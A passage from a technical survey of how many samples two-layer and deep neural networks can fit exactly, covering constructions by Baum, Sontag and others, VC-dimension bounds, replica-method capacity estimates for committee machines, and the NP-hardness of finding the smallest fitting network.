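Those other two corners show a small gap in the proof, which relies on general position to make the equations solvable. At the origin, v·x is 0 for every v, so no v gives (0, 0) a nonzero label. The same problem can arise whenever the hyperplane passes through the origin. Shifting all the samples by the same amount fixes it, and changing the hidden biases can produce the same effect as the shift.

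Each group of d samples gets its own slice, which contributes 0 at the samples of every other group. Each slice takes four units, so the total is 4⌈n/d⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, that is 100 slices, 400 units and 4,801 parameters. Baum's construction needs only 100 units because it uses slices only for the rarer label, which covers at most half the samples, and two units per slice instead of four.

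The triangular method of Zhang and colleagues halves the 400 units. It sorts the samples by their projection in some direction u and cuts the list into consecutive groups of d. Each group gets a single pair g, with its threshold just before the group, so the pair contributes only to that group and later ones. The first v fits the first group, the second v corrects the second group, and so on. This takes two units per group instead of four, so 200 ReLU units are enough for any real labels.

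The lecture notes *Memorization* describe the four-unit construction as "somewhat wacky" because it sets each unit's weights from a few samples and never adjusts them afterward. The construction provides very little information about how large a network must be for gradient descent to find a fit.

When the labels only name a class, a simpler shape can replace the linear function. Yun and colleagues use a tent, which rises from 0 to 1 at the hyperplane and falls back to 0 on the other side. They give the network one output per class and build one tent for every d samples of the same class. Each tent takes four ReLU units or two hard-tanh units. The output of a hard-tanh unit rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 and is flat on either side. Each class may need one more tent for its leftover samples, so 4n/d + 4C ReLU units are enough for C classes. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in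 ten classes, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so 106 ReLU units can fit any labelling of the training images if the images are in general position.

Three ReLU units are enough to form a tent, since r(t + 1) − 2r(t) + r(t − 1) is one. With two classes and a single output, only the rarer label needs tents. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, this requires at most 50 tents, or 150 ReLU units.

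### Why a sigmoid can replace two thresholds

Sigmoidal units, which are smooth versions of threshold units, can fit more samples than the same number of threshold units when the samples are badly placed. Sontag's *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* shows that k threshold units can fit every binary labeling of any k + 1 distinct points, while k sigmoidal units can do so for any 2k distinct points, and for even more with some sigmoids.

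The theorem requires σ to approach two different finite limits as its input goes to plus and minus infinity, and to have a nonzero slope at some point. The logistic function and hard-tanh meet both conditions. ReLU units don't, because they have no finite limit at plus infinity, and threshold units don't, because they have no nonzero slope at any point. The number of inputs does not matter, because the points can be projected onto a line.

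The proof uses a threshold network with an extra linear term that connects the inputs directly to the output. Along the line, f then has a constant slope interrupted by k steps. If the slope is upward, it can produce every label change from 0 to 1, while each change from 1 to 0 requires a downward step, whose height also determines where f next crosses zero. Among 2k + 2 points, the label changes at most 2k + 1 times, alternating in direction, so one direction occurs at most k times. Choosing the slope to produce the changes in the other direction leaves at most k changes for the steps.

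Sigmoids can imitate this network without the direct connection. A sigmoid with very large input weights acts almost like a threshold, and one with very small input weights and a bias that keeps it near a point where its slope is nonzero is almost linear. So k sigmoids can act as k − 1 thresholds and one linear term, which together handle 2(k − 1) + 2 = 2k points.

For 1,000 distinct samples, 500 sigmoids can therefore replace 999 thresholds. If the samples are in general position and have 10 inputs, however, 100 sigmoids are enough, because sigmoids can also imitate Baum's slices. Sontag conjectured that sigmoids would at least double the capacity in general position too, but proved a doubling only for specially chosen sets of points in the plane.

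The figure of 2k is exact for hard-tanh, and Sontag expected it to be nearly right for the logistic function. It is not an upper limit for all sigmoids, because Sontag also showed that with one smooth but very contrived sigmoid, a single unit can fit every dichotomy of any finite set. For real labels, k units with a continuous sigmoid can approximate any labels on any 2k − 1 points as closely as desired, so 501 units are enough for 1,000 samples.

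### The network as a map from weights to outputs

Another approach gives an exact fit to real labels with smooth units. For n fixed samples, let F(θ) be the list of n outputs the network produces with weights θ. Fitting every real labelling means F reaches every point of n-dimensional space.

The Jacobian of F is a matrix with one row per sample and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one weight. If the matrix has rank n at some weights θ₀, small adjustments to the weights can move the n outputs in any direction. By the inverse function theorem, the network can then produce every list of outputs close enough to F(θ₀).

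A desired list y may be far away, but F(θ₀) + εy is close if ε is small, so some weights θ₁ produce it. Rearranging gives

y = [F(θ₁) − F(θ₀)] / ε

The right side is the output of a two-layer network with twice as many hidden units. Half of them take their hidden weights from θ₁ and half from θ₀, and the division and the minus sign go into the output weights. The pair of ReLU units in Bubeck's construction is built the same way, and it is exact because a ReLU is linear on either side of its bend.

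Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy (1996), in *Size of Multilayer Networks for Exact Learning*, applied this argument to networks without hidden biases, where each unit has d + 1 weights. Rank n requires at least n weights, so it requires at least ⌈n/(d + 1)⌉ units. They proved that this many units can reach rank n when the samples are in general position. Doubling that number gives a sufficient width of 2⌈n/(d + 1)⌉. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, rank n requires at least 91 units, and a width of 182 is sufficient.

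Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy require σ to have a continuous derivative, finite limits at both ends, and a slope that decays fast enough that σ′(at)/σ′(t) tends to 0 as t grows whenever |a| > 1. The logistic function and the Gaussian bell curve meet this decay condition, but the arctangent does not, because its ratio tends to 1/a². Their conference paper only sketches the proof, in which they choose the hidden weights one unit at a time so that the new columns of the Jacobian are independent of the earlier ones.

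Madden and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, extended the result to a much wider range of units. They use only the derivatives with respect to the hidden input weights. For sample xᵢ and unit j these are

aⱼσ′(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ)xᵢ

which makes d columns per unit. Full rank fails only if certain determinants built from these columns all vanish. The determinants are analytic functions of the weights and samples, meaning that convergent power series describe them, and an analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero. It is therefore enough to find one nonzero coefficient in the series. With 10 inputs, 100 units supply the 1,000 columns needed for 1,000 samples, and doubling gives 200 units. In general, a width k is sufficient for almost every data set if k is even and kd ≥ 2n.

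A given data set could still be one of the exceptions. Madden and Thrampoulidis suggest testing it by drawing the hidden weights of half the network at random, on a suitable scale, and computing the rank of the matrix. If the rank is n, the full network can fit every real labelling of that data set.

The theorem requires σ to be analytic near at least one point and not to be a low-degree polynomial there. The logistic function, the arctangent and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) all qualify. The paper's abstract also lists ReLU as analytic at a point, but the degree condition excludes it here because ReLU is linear wherever it is analytic, and for linear functions the theorem covers at most d samples. The 200 ReLU units found above come from the explicit construction instead.

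*Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* (Madden, 2024) extends the rank argument to networks with more hidden layers. The number of units these networks need grows like the square root of n, because the number of weights between two hidden layers is the product of their widths.

### Where exact fitting becomes impossible

The map F also gives a lower limit on the number of hidden units. If the network has fewer weights than there are samples, F maps the space of weights into one of higher dimension. When σ has a continuous derivative, Sard's theorem implies that the set of outputs of F has zero volume, just as a smooth curve in the plane has zero area. Continuity alone is not enough, since a continuous curve can fill a square. Madden and Thrampoulidis conclude that whenever k(d + 2) < n, almost every list of real labels is impossible to fit exactly, wherever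 the samples lie.

A network with 10 inputs and 83 hidden units has 996 weights and biases, or 997 with an output bias, so it cannot fit every real-valued labelling of 1,000 samples. With 84 units, the parameter count no longer rules this out. The conclusion holds for ReLU even though it has no derivative at its bend, because the weight space divides into finitely many regions, and in each region the outputs are polynomials in the weights.

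For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, the results are:

| Hidden units | Labels | Samples | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | real | any distinct | 999 needed and enough |
| Threshold, Baum's slices | binary | general position | 100 enough |
| Sigmoid, Sontag | binary | any distinct | 500 enough |
| ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues | real | general position | 400 enough |
| ReLU, groups in order | real | general position | 200 enough |
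| ReLU, tents | binary | general position | 150 enough |
| Smooth, Madden and Thrampoulidis | real | almost every set | 200 enough |
| Smooth, Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy | real | general position | 182 enough |
| ReLU or continuously differentiable | real | any | 83 or fewer fail |

For smooth units and real labels, Madden and Thrampoulidis's upper and lower bounds on the number of hidden units needed differ by a factor of about 2.4, and most of this gap comes from the doubling step.

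The limit of 83 does not apply to binary labels, where only the sign of each output matters. For example, suppose 1,000 samples each have one input, drawn at random. Sontag observed that if the inputs satisfy no linear relation with rational coefficients, which is true of random inputs with probability one, then varying the input weight γ brings the list sin(γx₁), …, sin(γxₙ) as close as desired to any list of n numbers between −1 and 1. A single sine unit can therefore fit every dichotomy of the 1,000 samples and approximate any real labels to any accuracy. But it has far fewer than 1,000 weights, so it fits almost no list of real labels exactly.

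## What a fixed width cannot fit

Constructions like Baum's start from the samples and add units until the network can fit every labelling. If k and d are already fixed, we need the n at which some labelling must fail. A network of 100 threshold units with 10 inputs cannot fit every labelling of 1,002 samples on the moment curve, but it might do so for another set of that size. Counting dichotomies gives a limit on n that holds wherever the samples lie.

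### Multiplying the dichotomies

Baum and Haussler go through the network one unit at a time. On n given samples, a single hidden unit can realise at most C(n, d) dichotomies, by Cover's theorem, so k hidden units have at most C(n, d)ᵏ joint patterns of outputs. For each of these patterns, the output unit receives n points in k-dimensional space. It is a hyperplane too, so it can realise at most C(n, k) dichotomies of them. The whole network can therefore produce at most

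C(n, d)ᵏ × C(n, k)

labellings. If this product is below 2ⁿ, at least one labelling is out of reach.

For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, C(n, d) is about 2⁷⁹. With 11 hidden units the product is about 2⁹⁵², so the network cannot fit nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, however the samples are arranged. With 12 units the product is about 2¹⁰³⁷, so the count no longer rules out fitting every labelling. Fitting every labelling of a data set this size therefore takes at least 12 threshold units, and 100 are enough for any data set in general position.

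Baum and Haussler turn the product into a formula. By a theorem of Sauer, a threshold unit with v weights, counting its bias, realises at most (en/v)ᵛ dichotomies of n > v points, where e ≈ 2.718. The network has N = k + 1 computing units and W weights in all. For a given W and N, the product of the units' bounds is largest when every unit has the same number of weights, W/N, which gives

(eNn/W)^W

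Now let n = 2W log₂(eN). The bound becomes (2eN log₂(eN))^W, while 2ⁿ equals (eN)^(2W). The second number is larger, because eN exceeds 2 log₂(eN) for any network with a hidden unit. Hence

VC dimension < 2W log₂(eN)

For k = 100 and d = 10, W is 1,201 and N is 101, so the limit is about 19,500 samples. The simplification loosens this limit, since the original product already falls below 2ⁿ at about 12,350 samples.

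Baum's slices give a lower bound on the VC dimension of 2⌊k/2⌋d, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 1,000 here, or 1,001 with the sharper count from the moment curve. When k and d are large, this lower bound is close to W, so the upper and lower bounds differ by little more than a constant factor and the logarithm. Baum and Haussler did not know whether the logarithm was necessary.

According to *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (Maass, 1994), many researchers thought that a network of threshold units could not shatter more points than the sum of its units' VC dimensions. The VC dimension of a single threshold unit equals its number of weights, counting the bias.

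### Why the logarithm stays

Maass disproved the conjecture for networks with two hidden layers. For any m that is a power of 2, Maass built a network with at most 17m² connections that shatters a set of m² log₂ m points. The weights that change with the labelling are whole numbers from 1 to m, so each takes about log₂ m binary digits to write down, and a constant fraction of those digits store labels. (The points outnumber the 17m² connections only when m is above 2¹⁷, or 131,072.)

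For one hidden layer, the clearest proof is in *Tight Lower Bounds on the VC-dimension of Geometric Set Systems* (Csikós, Mustafa and Kupavskii, 2019), and it covers a very restricted kind of network, unions of k half-spaces. Such a union is a two-layer threshold network with every output weight equal to 1 and an output bias of −½, so f is positive when at least one hidden unit is on. The paper proves that for d ≥ 4 the VC dimension of these unions is of order dk log k, which matches the upper bound. Researchers had generally expected order dk, and several papers in learning theory had assumed it.

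Their proof starts from a family of axis-parallel boxes in d/2 dimensions, which Kupavskii, Mustafa and Pach constructed in 2016. For any subset of these boxes, there is a set of at most k points with exactly one point in each box of the subset and none in the other boxes. The number of boxes in the family is larger than k by a factor of order d log k.

The next step turns boxes into points and points into boxes. The interval from 2 to 5, a box in one dimension, becomes the point (2, 1/5) in the plane. A number q becomes the rectangle that runs from 0 to q horizontally and from 0 to 1/q vertically. The rectangle contains the point exactly when 2 ≤ q and 1/5 ≤ 1/q, that is, when q lies between 2 and 5. A box in d/2 dimensions consists of d/2 intervals, so it becomes a point with d coordinates. The large family of boxes is now a large set of points, and at most k boxes with a corner at the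 origin can pick out any subset of it.

Finally, half-spaces replace these boxes. Stretch each coordinate axis until every value that occurs among the points is more than d times the next smaller one. This preserves the order of the values, so boxes can still pick out the same subsets. Then replace the box with side lengths b₁ to b_d by the half-space

x₁/b₁ + x₂/b₂ + … + x_d/b_d ≤ d

For a point inside the box, each term is at most 1, so the point is in the half-space. For a point of the set outside the box, some term exceeds d, so the point is also outside the half-space. Unions of at most k half-spaces can therefore pick out any subset, which means they shatter the set.

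The shattered set has (⌊d/2⌋ − 1) × ⌊log₂ k⌋ × 2^(⌊log₂ k⌋ − 1) points. For 10 inputs and some powers of 2, it compares with the other figures as follows:

| Threshold units (k) | Parameters (W) | Memory capacity (kd + 1) | Points that unions shatter | 2W log₂(eN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 769 | 641 | 768 | 11,500 |
| 128 | 1,537 | 1,281 | 1,792 | 26,000 |
| 1,024 | 12,289 | 10,241 | 20,480 | 281,000 |
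| 8,192 | 98,305 | 81,921 | 212,992 | 2,840,000 |

With 128 or more units, the shattered set has more points than the network has parameters. The upper limit is 13 to 15 times larger, but that ratio no longer grows with k. For 100 units, the formula rounds k down to 64 and gives only 768 points, so 1,001 remains the better lower bound.

The construction requires d ≥ 4 because its boxes need at least two dimensions. Unions of k half-planes have VC dimension exactly 2k + 1, and unions of k half-spaces in three dimensions have VC dimension at most 4k, so neither has a logarithmic factor.

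The logarithmic factor was already known for general two-layer networks. Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov, in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, credit Akito Sakurai with proving in 1993 that two-layer threshold networks with real inputs have a VC dimension of order W log W. The 2019 result shows that the factor remains even when the output unit can only combine the hidden units with "or".

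### Limits for ReLU and smooth units

A similar count works for ReLU units, but it has to account for their outputs. A threshold unit outputs only which side of its hyperplane a sample lies on, whereas a ReLU unit also outputs a number that depends on its weights. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, first count the patterns of which hidden units are on at which samples. Within one pattern, f at each sample is a fixed polynomial in the network's weights, of degree 2 because it multiplies output weights by hidden weights. A lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren shows that n polynomials of degree 2 in W variables can produce at most 2(4en/W)^W sign patterns. Multiplying the two counts gives an upper bound on the number of labellings.

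For one hidden layer of ReLU units, their theorem gives

VC dimension ≤ 2 + (k(2d + 3) + 1) × log₂(4e(k + 2) log₂(2e(k + 2)))

The factor k(2d + 3) + 1 is W plus another k(d + 1), because the hidden weights and biases appear in both counts. For k = 100 and d = 10, the limit is about 30,600 samples, compared with 19,500 for threshold units. The 100 ReLU units can fit every labelling of 661 samples in general position, because 99 of them can form 33 of the tents described earlier. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, the same counting argument shows that five ReLU units cannot fit every labelling, but it does not rule out six.

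These limits have the right order of magnitude. *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Sakurai, 1998) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor when the number of layers is fixed. For ReLU networks, both bounds are of order W log k.

Smooth units have no such general limit. Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, describe a sigmoid that gives a two-layer network with only eight hidden units infinite VC dimension, even though the function is analytic, always increasing, convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. For the logistic function, however, Karpinski and Macintyre found upper bounds on the VC dimension using the function's exponential form.

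### Shattering every set

A network has a VC dimension of at least n if it can shatter just one set of n points. Sontag (1997) considered the stricter requirement that the network shatter every set of n points in general position, and proved that, for suitable analytic units, this takes at least (n − 1)/2 parameters.

The bound follows from the open region described earlier, which consists of sets of 2W + 2 points that a class with W parameters cannot shatter. Sets outside general position have zero volume, so this open region must contain sets in general position. A network with W parameters can therefore shatter every set of n points in general position only if n ≤ 2W + 1. For 1,000 samples, the network needs at least 500 parameters, which takes 42 hidden units with 10 inputs. Since 100 logistic units can imitate Baum's slices, the minimum width for a logistic network to shatter every set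 of 1,000 samples in general position is between 42 and 100. Sontag also proved a slightly weaker bound for piecewise-analytic functions, which include ReLU.

"Suitable" is a real restriction, because the theorem cannot apply to the single sine unit described earlier.

A larger VC dimension does not contradict the theorem, because the two results concern different sets of points. For example, 8,192 logistic units with 10 inputs have 98,305 parameters. They can approximate threshold units, so they shatter the set of 212,992 points in the last row of the table. Sontag's theorem implies that they cannot shatter some sets of 196,612 points in general position. The shattered set has a special arrangement, with coordinates that grow by factors of more than 10, and a builder rarely gets to choose where the samples lie.

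Threshold units show the same gap at smaller sizes. With 10 inputs, 128 threshold units can shatter one set of 1,792 points but cannot shatter some sets of 1,282. The memory capacity is therefore the safer figure for a builder who wants a guarantee before seeing the data.

### What more layers can do

Under Sontag's limit, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to n, even in deep networks. But Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that deep networks need only about √n parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the samples are not too close together. Their networks are only 12 units wide but have roughly √n layers.

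The first layers project the samples onto a line and scale them so that neighbours are at least 2 apart. Rounding down then gives every sample a different whole number, which serves as its address. The construction next divides the samples, in order along the line, into about √(n log n) groups. For 1,000 samples, that is about 100 groups of 10. The weights store two long whole numbers for each group. The first is the binary addresses of the group's samples written end to end, and the second is their labels written the same way. If the ten labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second number is 1011001011 in binary, or 715.

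Given a sample, the network retrieves the two numbers for that sample's group. The remaining layers split off one address at a time and compare it with the sample's address. When the addresses match, the network outputs the label in the corresponding position.

This construction needs very precise weights. Suppose the 1,000 samples have 10 inputs, lie within distance 1 of the origin and are at least 0.01 apart. Each address then takes 33 binary digits, so the number that holds ten addresses has 330, far more than the 53 significant binary digits of an ordinary double-precision number. Vardi and colleagues proved that a network with W weights of B binary digits each has a VC dimension at most of order WB + W log W, so a network with only about √n weights needs roughly √n digits in each to fit every labelling of n samples. A fixed network with 32-bit weights needs at least 32 of them to fit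 every labelling of 1,000 samples, whatever its shape, because 31 such weights have only 2⁹⁹² settings, fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings.

With the depth limited to L layers, the construction by Vardi and colleagues needs about n/L parameters, again apart from logarithmic factors. No construction can do much better, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with L layers and W parameters is at most of order WL log W. In contrast to Sontag's theorem, deep networks need hardly more parameters to fit every well-separated set of samples than to fit one favourable set.

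Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, give the trade-off in terms of width. Let each of L hidden layers have k units, let the samples lie in a ball of radius 1 at distances of at least δ from one another, and let there be q possible labels. For a fixed number of inputs, they construct networks that fit any such data set with

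k²L² log k of order at most n(log(1/δ) + log q)

They also proved that any architecture that can fit all such data sets must have k²L² at least of the order of the larger of

n log q/(log n + log q) and min(n, log²(1/δ))

With two labels and a δ that shrinks like a power of 1/n, both results put k²L² near n, up to logarithmic factors. Many combinations of width and depth are therefore possible, as long as kL is around √n. The saving in parameters disappears if samples can be so close that log(1/δ) is of order n. In that case k²L must be at least of order n, so the number of parameters is again proportional to the number of samples.

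A single hidden layer needs more than the roughly √n units that setting L = 1 in these formulas would give. The k² comes from the weights between consecutive hidden layers, which a two-layer network does not have. Its parameter count grows only in proportion to k, and the VC bound for ReLU units then requires W to be at least of order n/log n, however well separated the samples are. The construction also always uses at least 13 hidden layers.

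A single hidden layer also needs many units to find the last binary digit of a whole number. f must switch between low and high each time the number increases by 1, which makes 1,023 switches over the 10-digit binary numbers from 0 to 1,023. As with the alternating labels on a line, k ReLU units give f at most k + 1 straight pieces, and each piece allows at most one switch, so the task takes at least 1,022 units. Each further digit roughly doubles that number.

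A network with L hidden layers of k units can produce up to (k + 1)ᴸ straight pieces, because each layer can fold the pieces from the previous one. Bartlett and colleagues cite a construction by Matus Telgarsky that computes the last of m digits using a number of layers and parameters proportional to m. A deep network therefore needs a few more units for each extra digit, while a single hidden layer has to double its width.

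## How many random labels a network can fit

A network with 10 inputs needs 100 threshold units to fit 1,000 samples whose labels alternate along the moment curve, and each unit can account for ten label changes. If the labels come from coin tosses instead, they change at about half of the 999 gaps between consecutive samples, so about 50 units should be enough for a typical labelling.

The random-label capacity of a network is the largest number of random points with random labels that it can fit with probability near one when the network is large. Unlike the memory capacity, it doesn't require the network to fit rare labellings such as the alternating one. Researchers usually express it in samples per weight.

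### Counting label changes

For points on the moment curve, Kowalczyk found the exact number of labellings that a threshold network can fit. The first point's label and the gaps where the label changes determine a dichotomy, so 2 × binom(n − 1, j) dichotomies have exactly j changes. A network with k threshold units can realise those with at most kd changes and no others. The total is

2 × [binom(n − 1, 0) + binom(n − 1, 1) + … + binom(n − 1, kd)] = C(n, kd)

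This is Cover's count for a single hyperplane with kd inputs. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, the network can fit 0.1% of labellings with 45 units, 53% with 50 and 99.9% with 55.

The count also holds for some sets of points that are not on the curve. Kowalczyk proved that the number of realisable dichotomies stays the same while the points move, as long as they stay in general position. Random data has a positive probability of forming a set that can be reached from the curve in this way. Kowalczyk left open whether any set in general position has a smaller count than sets on the curve.

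Kowalczyk defined capacity as the largest n for which the network can, with probability one, realise half the dichotomies of n random points. This capacity lies between kd + 1 and 2(kd + 1), so it is at most about two samples per hidden weight. Because the definition requires probability one, failure on a very unlikely group of point sets is enough to keep the capacity this low. Calculations for typical random points give more than two samples per weight when k is large. If those calculations are right, the probability of drawing a point set on which the network fails must shrink towards zero as the network grows.

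### Measuring the volume of solutions

Those calculations use a method that Elizabeth Gardner introduced in 1988, partly with Bernard Derrida. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Urbanczik, 2002) explains it for a single threshold unit with d weights and no bias.

Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so let its length be 1. The possible weight vectors then form a sphere, whose total volume we set to 1. Each labelled sample rules out the half of the sphere that gives it the wrong label. Let V be the volume that remains after n samples. The unit can fit the samples if V is positive.

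We can't tell from the average of V over random data sets when this stops. Any given weight vector gets n random labels right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the average is 2⁻ⁿ, which is never zero. Yet Cover's theorem implies that when d is large and n is well above 2d, V is zero for almost every data set. The few data sets with unusually large V account for the average. Gardner instead averaged ln V, which reflects typical data sets and falls to minus infinity as V goes to zero.

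Averaging ln V directly is hard, but averaging Vᵐ is easier when m is a whole number. Vᵐ is the volume of all lists of m weight vectors, called replicas, in which every vector fits every sample. Because the samples are independent, its average splits into n identical factors, which depend only on the overlaps (inner products) between replicas. The replica method finds a formula for this average at whole m and extends it to m near 0, where (Vᵐ − 1)/m approaches ln V.

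The simplest version assumes that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. The average of ln V per weight is then the minimum over q of an expression that, for q near 1, behaves like

(2 − α)/4 × q/(1 − q) + ½ ln(1 − q)

where α = n/d. The overlap approaches 1 as the solutions shrink to a single weight vector. If α is below 2, the expression rises to plus infinity as q approaches 1, so the minimum is finite and solutions exist. If α is 2 or more, it falls to minus infinity and the volume vanishes. This agrees with Cover's two samples per weight.

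The method has no general proof, because a formula derived for whole-number m may be wrong near m = 0. The assumption that all overlaps are equal, known as replica symmetry, can also be false. It holds for a single threshold unit, whose solutions form one convex region. With hidden units, the solutions can split into separate regions, and solutions in the same region are then more alike than solutions in different regions. The first correction allows two overlap values, and the full version allows a continuous range. In the cases below, each correction lowers the calculated capacity.

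### Committees with separate inputs

Most of the calculations for two-layer networks concern committee machines, which have fixed output weights and learn only their hidden weights. If the hidden units output 1 or −1 and all the output weights are 1, the network's output is the majority vote of its hidden units.

In a fully connected committee, each of the k hidden units receives all d inputs, so there are kd hidden weights. A tree-like committee divides the inputs into k separate groups of d/k and connects each unit to its own group, so it has only d hidden weights for any k.

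A tree-like committee of k threshold units, with d/k inputs per unit and fixed output weights, can produce at most C(n, d/k)ᵏ labellings of n samples. This bound follows Baum and Haussler in multiplying the number of dichotomies each unit can produce, C(n, d/k). For three units and many inputs, it falls below 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings, at 5.42 samples per weight. This limit on samples per weight grows like log k as k increases.

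Stojnic (2023), in *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer*, proved a tighter upper bound for three and five units. Suppose the hidden units' weighted sums are k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Let z be the average squared length of the smallest change to these sums that corrects the vote, counting zero when the vote is already right. In the limit of many inputs, the committee almost certainly cannot fit more than d/z random samples.

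With one unit, the vote is right half the time. Otherwise the sum has to move to zero, a squared distance of 1 on average, so z = ½ and the limit is 2d samples. With three units, the vote is again right half the time. One unit has to switch in three-eighths of cases, and two in the remaining eighth. We can switch the units closest to their thresholds, which lowers z to about 0.248 and raises the limit to 4.02d.

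These limits match the replica-symmetric predictions of the 1990s and turn them into proved upper bounds. But they grow like √k, so for large committees they are weaker than the counting limit. Stojnic (2023), in *Lifted RDT based capacity analysis of the 1-hidden layer treelike sign perceptrons*, then proved a bound that improves on the counting limit for committees of every size. In samples per weight, the three upper limits are:

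| Threshold units (k) | Counting dichotomies | Stojnic's first bound | Stojnic's lifted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.02 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 6.43 | 5.77 | 4.03 |
| 7 | 7.05 | 7.31 | 4.39 |

Stojnic's bounds are for normally distributed inputs, units without biases, and an odd k that stays fixed while d grows without limit. They do not show that a committee can fit this many samples.

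For very large tree-like committees, Monasson and Zecchina (1995), in *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, used the replica method to estimate the capacity itself. They divided the volume of solutions into pieces, one for each pattern of hidden outputs on the samples. The logarithm of the number of pieces, per weight, is approximately ln k − π²α²/256. It reaches zero, and the solutions run out, at

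α = (16/π)√(ln k)

This growth is very slow, since squaring the number of units multiplies the capacity by only about 1.4. The formula also fails for small committees, giving 7.1 samples per weight for seven units when the proved limit is 4.39.

*Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Nishiyama and Ohzeki, 2024) reports that earlier replica calculations found the same √(log k) growth in capacity per weight for fully connected committees of threshold units. The proved results leave a wider range, from the roughly one sample per weight that Baum's slices guarantee to an upper limit of order log k from counting dichotomies.

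### Why ReLU capacity levels off

For ReLU units, the calculated capacity per weight approaches a finite limit as k grows. With equal overlaps, the limit for a wide tree-like committee is

2 × (mean squared slope of σ) / (variance of σ)

where the input to σ follows a standard bell curve. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1 equally often, so its mean squared slope is ½. The variance of its output is about 0.341, which gives 2.93 samples per weight. A threshold unit has an infinitely steep step, so for threshold units the formula gives no finite limit.

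Allowing two overlap values lowers the ReLU figure to 2.664. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2024) does the full calculation and finds about 2.650. It locates the transition by extrapolating from smaller values of α, using an unproved scaling law. *Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks* (Stojnic, 2024) reaches almost the same figure by a different method, whose first three levels give 2.934, 2.664 and 2.653.

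These figures are for very wide committees. For fixed widths, *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (Stojnic, 2024) proves upper bounds of 3.81 samples per weight for two ReLU units and about 3.1 for four. The bounds keep falling towards 2.93 as the width grows. Adding units to a tree-like committee only divides the same d weights into smaller groups, so we have no reason to expect its capacity to rise. But the falling upper bounds do not prove that the capacity itself falls.

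### When every unit sees every input

Nishiyama and Ohzeki extended the calculation to fully connected committees of k hidden units with ReLU or other continuous activations, where half the output weights are 1 and half are −1. The units share their inputs, so their weight vectors can be correlated. After each hidden weight vector is multiplied by its output weight, the calculated overlap between any two is −1/(k − 1), the lowest value that all pairs among k vectors of equal length can have at once. They interpret this as a division of labour, in which different units memorise different samples.

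To account for this coordination, the equal-overlap formula subtracts the square of the mean slope from both the numerator and the denominator. For ReLU, the mean slope is ½, so the capacity rises from 2.93 to 5.50 samples per weight. A quadratic unit, σ(t) = t², has a mean slope of zero, so its capacity doesn't change. The table gives the calculated capacities of wide committees in samples per hidden weight. The error function, erf, is a smooth sigmoid.

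| Hidden unit | Tree-like, equal overlaps | Tree-like, two overlaps | Fully connected, equal overlaps | Fully connected, two overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 5.504 | 3.812 |
| erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 7.223 | 4.186 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 3.375 | 4 | 3.375 |

The correction is much larger for fully connected ReLU and erf committees than for tree-like ones. In the calculation for fully connected ReLU committees, the solutions split into separate regions at about 0.9 samples per weight, far below capacity, so the equal-overlap figure of 5.504 is unreliable. Nishiyama and Ohzeki allowed only two overlap values, so the true capacities could be lower still.

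All the wide-committee figures are derived by taking d to infinity first and k afterwards, so they apply only when there are many more inputs than hidden units. A ReLU committee with 1,000 inputs and 20 units roughly meets this condition. It has 20,000 hidden weights and is predicted to fit about 76,000 random labels. The calculation is well outside its range for 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, where the same ratio would give 27 units, more than the number of inputs.

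Nishiyama and Ohzeki also trained fully connected committees on random data, since a network that fitted more labels than the calculated capacity would refute the theory. Each committee had about 10,000 hidden weights and between 0.5 and 50 inputs per unit. The ReLU committees began to fail at about 2.5 samples per weight, whatever the ratio of inputs to units. The failure point for erf committees varied with that ratio and was about 3.8 samples per weight at 50 inputs per unit. Both figures are below the calculated capacities, which is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it, because gradient descent can fail to find solutions that exist.

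## Whether training finds a small network

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Baum's construction places each slice around a chosen group of samples, whereas training usually starts from random weights and gradually changes them to reduce the error. Training may need many more units than the smallest network that fits the samples.

### The smallest network is hard to find

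A single threshold unit is easy to train. Each sample puts one linear inequality on the weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all, if any exist, in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data). But Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold units and one threshold output unit can fit a given set of samples with binary inputs. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would lead to one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has such a method.

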